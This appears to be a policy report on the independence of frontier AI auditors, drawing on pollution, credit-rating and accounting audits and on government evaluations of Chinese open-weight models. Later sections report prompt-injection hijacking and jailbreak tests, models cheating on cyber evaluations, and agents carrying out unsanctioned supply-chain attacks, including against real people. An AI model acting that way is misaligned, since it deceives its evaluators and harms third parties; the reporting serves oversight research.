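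Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They consider Level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues set Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company as a whole. At Level 3, auditors take even less on trust, and at Level 4 they can rule out serious deception by the company.

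Nobody can carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4 yet, and METR's experience suggests why. The investigators tested OpenAI's claim about how complete its transcripts were by tracing random messages to their authors. But OpenAI had supplied the messages, so the test would have been more likely to catch an accidental omission than deliberate fraud. An auditor at Level 4 would need to check the company's records against something the company didn't control.

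Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which should reveal any shares they own in a developer. An auditor who owns such shares could lose money by publishing a damaging report, even if the developer isn't paying for the audit. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

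Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that might carry out these audits. They know the practical problems better than most people, but they also have an interest in a larger market for audits and in standards that their own employers can meet. This is a reason to let someone else decide whether an auditor has complied, and Brundage and colleagues call for a separate body to oversee auditors. It doesn't justify dismissing the proposals, most of which would make auditors' work harder.

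### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has explained how its members use outside assessors and why they don't give them full access. Repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and can reveal trade secrets or require infrastructure that the developer can't share securely. Detailed documents about a model's safeguards could help people bypass them. The Forum also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

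Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with grey-box access can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Other industries deal with similar risks through confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file, and Charnock and colleagues think AI developers could do the same. METR's investigation partly supports this view, since OpenAI let the team work on its premises and analyse more than a thousand transcripts that the company said were unredacted.

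Security concerns are also a better reason for controlling how evaluators handle information than for controlling what they investigate. OpenAI could have protected its trade secrets just as well if METR had chosen the dates, although a longer period would have taken more of its staff's time.

The Forum's report describes three purposes of outside assessment, only two of which involve checking the developer. Assessors may confirm that the company did its own tests properly, or they may test the model with their own methods. But a developer may also bring them in because it lacks staff or expertise, in which case they are closer to contractors helping with the company's internal work. A company can call all three third-party testing in its safety documents, so readers need to know which one it paid for to judge how much reassurance the testing offers.

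### Evaluators inside the company

The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators access earlier. Evaluators usually see a model shortly before its release, but most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing the final version couldn't have caught the problem, and that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as its employees.

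Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November Apollo Research described a pilot at OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months looking at training, testing and internal use of models. The pilot produced public reports and an account of the limits the evaluators had met.

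Six people for four months is a big improvement on three people for six days. Embedded evaluators can notice problems the contract didn't anticipate and learn which questions to ask by talking to the staff. They would also more easily tell when a company had given them unrepresentative records.

The drawback of embedding evaluators is that they get closer to the people they are judging. An evaluator who works alongside a team for four months may find it harder to write that the team was careless, and may start thinking about a job there. The company also controls the evaluator's access to the building and computers. If Apollo followed its usual policy, OpenAI paid for the pilot as well. These problems don't make embedding a bad idea, because evaluators can only report what they can see. But the arrangement is voluntary, so a company can end it when it becomes uncomfortable, and neither pledge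 gives evaluators a legal right to stay.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The Accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

A private audit could still do some good. A company that has publicly promised one will find it awkward to skip it, and its board will have someone other than its own staff to question. The main objection is that companies choose their own auditors. A developer could speak to several firms and hire the one that asked for the least access, and the others would learn to ask for less. METR acknowledged that its relationships with developers affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, even though they weren't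 paying it. An auditor whose income depends on such a relationship will have more to lose, and experiments in other industries have measured the effect of that dependence.

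## What do other audited industries show about who should choose and pay the auditor?

Factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. In 2009, economists and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year experiment that changed this for about half of the participating factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors became much more honest under the new arrangement and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment assigned factories to the two groups at random, so other differences between them are unlikely to explain the results. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators.

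### The old system in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

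But a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some tests. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

To find out how inaccurate the reports were, the economists sent engineers to measure the same pollutants again. The legal limit for particles from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old system reported 93% of plants within the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one just inside the limit, because it would pass without attracting much attention.

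### The reform and its results

The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 got the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
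- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, the engineers found that 56% of readings were within the legal limits, while the auditors reported almost 85%. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limits, about one in three of the passes they reported was false under the old system and about one in twelve under the new one.

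Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant in the reformed group than at one under the old system. So the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

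The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was less than 50% over. An honest report was therefore much more likely to bring serious penalties for a very dirty plant than for a slightly dirty one. Without those penalties, the auditors might have become just as honest while the plants changed nothing.

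### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all the parts at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, it will look for a lenient one. If someone else chooses but the fee is too low, the auditor will skip the tests. Re-checks alone still leave auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, and an auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can keep the extra money and work as before.

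There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the reform. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the reformed plants, with no similar rise at the others. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at all the reformed plants at once, so there was no randomised comparison. There is weaker evidence that, at plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate after engineers had re-checked one of their clients.

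Both pieces of evidence concern checking and rewarding accuracy, not who chooses the auditor. Supporters of a common fund for AI audits can fairly cite the Gujarat results in support of a package of reforms that includes one, but those results don't show that a fund would work by itself.

The old system was also so corrupt that almost any serious reform might have improved it. An AI evaluator that already publishes unwelcome findings has less room to improve. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants to find ways to influence the engineers who did the re-checks.

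The study convinced Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment and re-checks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie, which supported the study, dates the regulator's approval to 2012 and the revised scheme to January 2015. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the experimental system cost about $1,300 more per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

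### Credit ratings and the companies that buy them

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for the ratings. Around 1970 the big agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, perhaps partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

Moody's was already charging companies for ratings when Standard & Poor's (S&P) began to do so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from the 1970s. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After S&P began charging companies, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where a generous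 rating was worth more to the agency or the issuer.

This wasn't an experiment, and S&P could have changed its methods for other reasons in the same year. But a general change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings. Later research by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

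Competition between credit rating agencies paid by issuers seems to have made their ratings worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took more of the market, ratings from S&P and Moody's rose and became worse at predicting default. But Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, started rating it too. Having more AI auditors may therefore not help much if they all compete for the same developers' approval.

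After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. Issuers still choose and pay most rating agencies.

### Company accounts before and after 2002

American companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron's accounts turned out to be fraudulent, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. At the time, large audit firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte's review of Andersen, released about a month after the bankruptcy, was favourable.

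Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects audit firms, including the largest ones every year, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, so they can't punish it by refusing to pay. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors may do for companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor.

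Congress added outside checks but left the company to make that choice and pay its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act didn't require it.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Some countries let American inspectors visit these auditors, and others didn't. This shows the effect of inspections more clearly than comparing audits before and after 2002, because the Act also changed much else, including executives' personal responsibility for their companies' accounts. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a company might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating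 their earnings.

This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because countries that let inspectors in may have had better auditors for other reasons. It still suggests that inspection improves audits even when the client pays for them. But inspection doesn't make audits consistently good. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

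Inspections also work badly if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. Former PCAOB employees who had moved to the audit firm KPMG, and a PCAOB employee who hoped to join it, gave the firm confidential lists of planned inspections. KPMG staff then reviewed their paperwork for those audits and changed some of it. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In Gujarat, auditors knew that engineers would re-check one in five readings, but not which ones.

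The PCAOB doesn't publish all its findings and is exposed to political pressure. By law it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year. The SEC appoints the board's members and removed its chair in 2021. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the measure didn't pass the Senate. A body that supervised AI auditors would need some of the same protection as the auditors.

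### What nine audit regimes have in common

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine high-risk areas. Eight are American, including aviation, medical devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and the ninth is the EU's regulation of large online platforms. The paper divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, because a government may do one and leave the others to private firms.

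They then propose three steps for deciding who should do each part of an AI audit.

1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the work involves sensitive information. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. Private firms can expand more quickly when there are many audits to do.
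3. Match the work to the kind of auditor that best combines the independence and resources it needs.

Governments do more of the auditing themselves when the work is critical and a few companies dominate the industry. They are heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, for example. But they leave most testing of radio devices to private firms, because there are many devices, the tests are fairly standard and a faulty device rarely does much harm.

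For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They think private firms could do most reviews of company governance and security, and simpler tests that only require prompting the model, as long as a public body supervises them. This division seems sensible because it gives governments the work where a leak would do the most damage and where private firms would have the most trouble getting access.

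The evidence behind it is limited, though, because the study describes what governments do and doesn't measure whether their audits work. Putting a public body in charge of a critical audit also doesn't ensure that it will do the critical parts itself. In aviation, the regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

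The study also leaves open how critical AI audits are. On its scale from 1 to 3, which includes market concentration and public attention as well as risk, company accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on assumptions about its dangers and the future of the industry. Some of the measures are also rough, such as the public attention score, which is based on the number of Google News results.

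Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of audit staff. They got there partly by scaling other regulators' staff to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year:

| Area | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
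| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing it needs. The figure for company accounts also counts only the two SEC officials who handle the PCAOB's appointments and budget, and leaves out the PCAOB's own staff of roughly 900. Including them would raise the scaled estimate to about 150.

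They also asked 11 people with experience of AI auditing how much work it involves, and estimated from the answers that one kind of in-depth test on one model could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks were high. Even the low end would take up a tenth of UK AISI's roughly 100 staff. A government that wants to test several companies' models thoroughly could therefore plausibly need "hundreds" of staff, though this is only a rough figure.

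### How much of this applies to AI?

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | What can expose a wrong report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Seldom anyone | A second measurement |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Independent engineers | A second measurement, usually within weeks |
| Credit ratings | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | The SEC | A default, perhaps years later |
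| US company accounts | The company's independent directors | The company | The PCAOB | An inspection, a correction to the accounts or a bankruptcy |
| Frontier AI models | Usually the developer | Donors or the developer | Usually nobody | A second test or an incident |

If accountants and pollution engineers slant their reports in favor of clients who can replace them, there is no obvious reason to expect AI evaluators to be immune to the same conflict of interest. The remedies used in those industries, however, are harder to apply to AI evaluation.

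One difficulty is deciding what counts as an accurate AI audit. Gujarat's auditors and engineers measured the same chimney in the same way, against the same limit. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI model can be used in so many settings that nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong.

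Paying auditors for accuracy could therefore backfire. If honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, a bonus for matching a second evaluator's conclusion rewards auditors for guessing what it will be. They might learn to avoid unusual conclusions, including correct ones.

Some AI tests would be easier to re-check than a factory's wastewater. If the developer keeps the exact version of the model and the evaluator keeps full records, another body could repeat an automated test within days. But repeating a study of whether chatbots help beginners with dangerous laboratory work takes months and requires new participants. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by then, as OpenAI had with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, but if a model causes no disaster for five years, that could be because it was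 safe or because of luck.

There are also few qualified AI evaluators. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. English local government shows what can happen when there are too few auditors. An independent company appoints auditors for nearly all councils and other local bodies, so a council can't easily choose a lenient one. But audit firms were short of staff, and only about 1% of these bodies had audited accounts by the September 2023 deadline.

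Changing auditors often would also waste what they learn about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need a lot of time to understand a client. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation, since METR learned about some of the forged transcripts only on its third visit to OpenAI. But an evaluator that stays longer also has more reason to keep the developer happy.

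The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, and there were hundreds to choose from, so no single plant mattered much to its income. An AI evaluator may have only five or six possible clients. Even if someone else assigned the audits, the evaluator would meet the same companies again and might want other work from them. Duflo and colleagues note that a market with only a few auditors can encourage honesty, because each has a reputation to protect, but they add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without a regulator.

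The plants in Gujarat were also much weaker than AI developers. They were small and medium-sized businesses, and the regulator could have their electricity cut off if they refused an audit. A frontier developer in Britain can still legally turn an evaluator away, which makes it difficult for anyone else to choose the evaluator.

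## Do government and private evaluators report different things about the same models?

In Gujarat, engineers exposed dishonest auditors by measuring the same chimneys again. Evaluations of open-weight AI models can be checked in a similar way, because anyone can download and run the models. The US government's centre, UK AISI and Epoch AI have all tested leading Chinese open-weight models and estimated how far they trail the best closed models, which are mostly American. If the US centre were slanting its results to favour American AI, its estimates should show a larger gap than the other two.

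### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

The US centre, then called CAISI, compared three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. iHLS reported that the scores were similar on science and general knowledge.

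To compare costs, CAISI chose GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1, and calculated what each cost to run across 13 benchmarks. GPT-5-mini was 35% cheaper on average. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but on those figures it cost about 54% more. A comparison with Opus 4, which is much more expensive, would probably have favoured DeepSeek. CAISI's choice was still reasonable, since a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the job.

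CAISI measured security in two main ways. To test for agent hijacking, it planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read while doing a task for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. To test the models' safeguards, CAISI made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

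The gap on jailbreaking is too large to dismiss, but NIST's announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. "Twelve times" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company considering DeepSeek would want to know which. Ticong (2025) noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. That is a fair test for a business that plans to do the same. But people use GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a company's service, which can add its own filters, so the comparison may partly reflect those filters rather than the models themselves.

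The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made much stronger claims than CAISI's technical staff. He said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report, as quoted by MeriTalk, said that including a model did not assert its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and acknowledged that its measurements had known limitations. CAISI had also tested models from one Chinese company, so its results are not evidence about French or Korean models.

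Lutnick didn't need to change any numbers to do this. His statement was in the second paragraph of NIST's announcement, after a short summary of the main findings but before the detailed figures, so many readers will have read his interpretation before they saw how large the gaps were. At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he would have had to wait half an hour after publication before commenting.

### How far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

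In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. It reached this figure with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated each model's ability from its results and converted the estimate into points. V4 Pro got 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999, which means Opus 4.6 would solve about 76% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's ability was similar to GPT-5's, which had come out eight months earlier.

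DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's table of scores makes it fairly easy to see how both could be right. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was within about five percentage points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It fell well behind on the other three:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
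| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 46% | 32% |

These three benchmarks make up about half of V4 Pro's overall result because CAISI gave five subjects equal weight and had only one test each for cyber skills and abstract reasoning. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the score for the full set.

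CAISI built two of the three benchmarks itself, which might look suspicious, but it says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. V4 Pro might also do worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 because their tasks aren't public, so a developer can't easily train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

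UK AISI tested V4 Pro only on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. It did worse on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier in cyber skills. That puts V4 Pro more than seven months behind on this test, outside UK AISI's headline range. UK AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them.

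Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index, on which the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That figure is not based on V4 Pro alone.

### Why the estimates differ

| Evaluator | Model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
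| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The GLM-5.2 results are the most useful because CAISI and UK AISI assessed the model's cyber skills in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its closest match was Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same match on its short tasks, although the two institutes used different tests. This agreement suggests that CAISI did not exaggerate the American lead here, though this would have been an obvious place to do so.

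The agreement isn't fully independent confirmation. The institutes have worked together since 2024, and CAISI runs its tests with Inspect, software that UK AISI developed, so a fault in Inspect could affect both results. But the agreement is hard to reconcile with CAISI routinely marking Chinese models down.

Private evaluators don't consistently report smaller gaps than governments either. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber. That gap is larger than either government found for GLM-5.2 on its main cyber measure, but it is for a later model.

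Much of the remaining difference comes from which subjects and tests evaluators choose. For example, CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. These are Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified when CNA reported them. Evaluators who each ran only one of these tests could honestly reach different conclusions about how close the models are.

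A lag in months is also a coarse measure. UK AISI matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks, and CAISI matched it with GPT-5 overall. Those two models came out three months apart, which accounts for the whole difference between the estimates of five and eight months. A lag in months also doesn't show how far the frontier has moved since the matching model came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind by this method because it matches GPT-5.4, but a newer closed model was already nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the same index.

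The choice of dates can change the apparent trend. UK AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months for models released in most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. These findings don't conflict, because they cover different skills and periods, but a minister could quote whichever one supported their position.

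The choice of reference model affects cost comparisons most. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was about as capable and wasn't much more expensive per token (developers charge by the token, a small piece of text). V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Neither comparison is wrong, but CAISI's is more useful to someone shopping for a cheap model, and UK AISI's to someone worried about how cheaply a criminal could get the cyber skills of a recent frontier model.

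Technical choices also affect results. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. In its study of open-weight models, it therefore rechecked its matches with a limit 20 times higher, and they didn't change. Even one institute can report different scores for the same model on the same test. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into an attack, but reported 24% in a joint assessment with UK AISI later that month.

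Hosting can make a model look worse than it is. Researchers with private tests often use another company's servers to avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, and those servers may run the model badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on a science quiz. That check would catch a large error but might miss one that appears only in long agent tasks, where V4 Pro did worst. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly.

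After all this, little disagreement is left for bias to explain. It is also unclear which way bias would push the estimates. An administration that wants to sell American AI would like them to show a large lead, but one that wants money for a race with China might prefer a small one. UK AISI, which uses its estimate to urge companies to improve their defences, might also find a small gap more useful.

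### Who publishes unwelcome results?

CAISI has published several findings that don't fit Lutnick's claim that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted. One is V4 Pro's cost advantage. CAISI also reported that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks it used succeeded against GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most malicious cyber requests even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher on a mathematics contest than Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, though the difference is within the margin of error.

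The same report contains plenty of criticism. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop working exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' extra filters switched on, as they are for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 without any such filters. It explained this difference in an appendix and warned in its summary that anyone running an open-weight model can bypass the model's safeguards.

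These are signs of independence in practice, but they all concern Chinese models. It takes more independence to publish findings that embarrass an American developer, a minister or the evaluator itself, and UK AISI has published all three kinds in 2026.

In July, the UK government's evaluation body reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which weakens confidence in its scores. On 28 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gave the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the figures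 don't show how often the public version would carry out such attacks.

UK AISI had also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. The disclosure was awkward for Anthropic and for the government, whose institute had failed to contain the agents. The incident might have become public anyway because real people were affected, but UK AISI could have published only a short statement about its security instead of investigating the model's behaviour publicly.

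These reports are more impressive because UK AISI had already lost some of its access to new American models in September. An institute mainly concerned with keeping its access would have had good reason to delay the report on Astra.

The US centre has published no comparable report on misconduct by an American model. It has confidentiality agreements with developers, but UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has named both companies' models. Confidentiality therefore explains at most part of the difference, unless the American agreements are much stricter. The two institutes' measurements mostly agree, so they differ most clearly in which results they publish.

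METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example of an unwelcome report from a private evaluator. In June 2026, METR also declined to call its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" robust. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR could have attracted more attention with a confident number, so this counts in favour of its honesty, but it is weak evidence of its independence from OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to object.

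### What would a fair test of bias look like?

To separate bias from differences in method, two evaluators would have to test the same version of each model, with the same safeguards enabled, the same tasks and the same limits on computing power. They would also have to write down in advance how they would score the answers and compare the models. Each would then run the tests and analyse its results without seeing the other's, and publish its results whatever they were.

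Comparisons that test for bias would need to include both American and Chinese models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US centre scored an American model at 80% and a Chinese one at 60%, while UK AISI scored them at 74% and 62%. A longer time limit at the US centre might raise both of its scores, but it wouldn't easily explain why the American model scored higher there than at UK AISI while the Chinese model scored lower. One such result could be chance, but the same pattern across ten pairs of models would be hard to explain without some kind of bias.

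The plan would also have to cover how much effort evaluators put into getting each model's best performance. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. If CAISI hadn't used the prompt, it would have underrated a Chinese model without falsifying anything. Evaluators also need to use the same test for each model. CAISI (2025) measured censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions than in the DeepSeek report, and it warned readers not to compare the scores.

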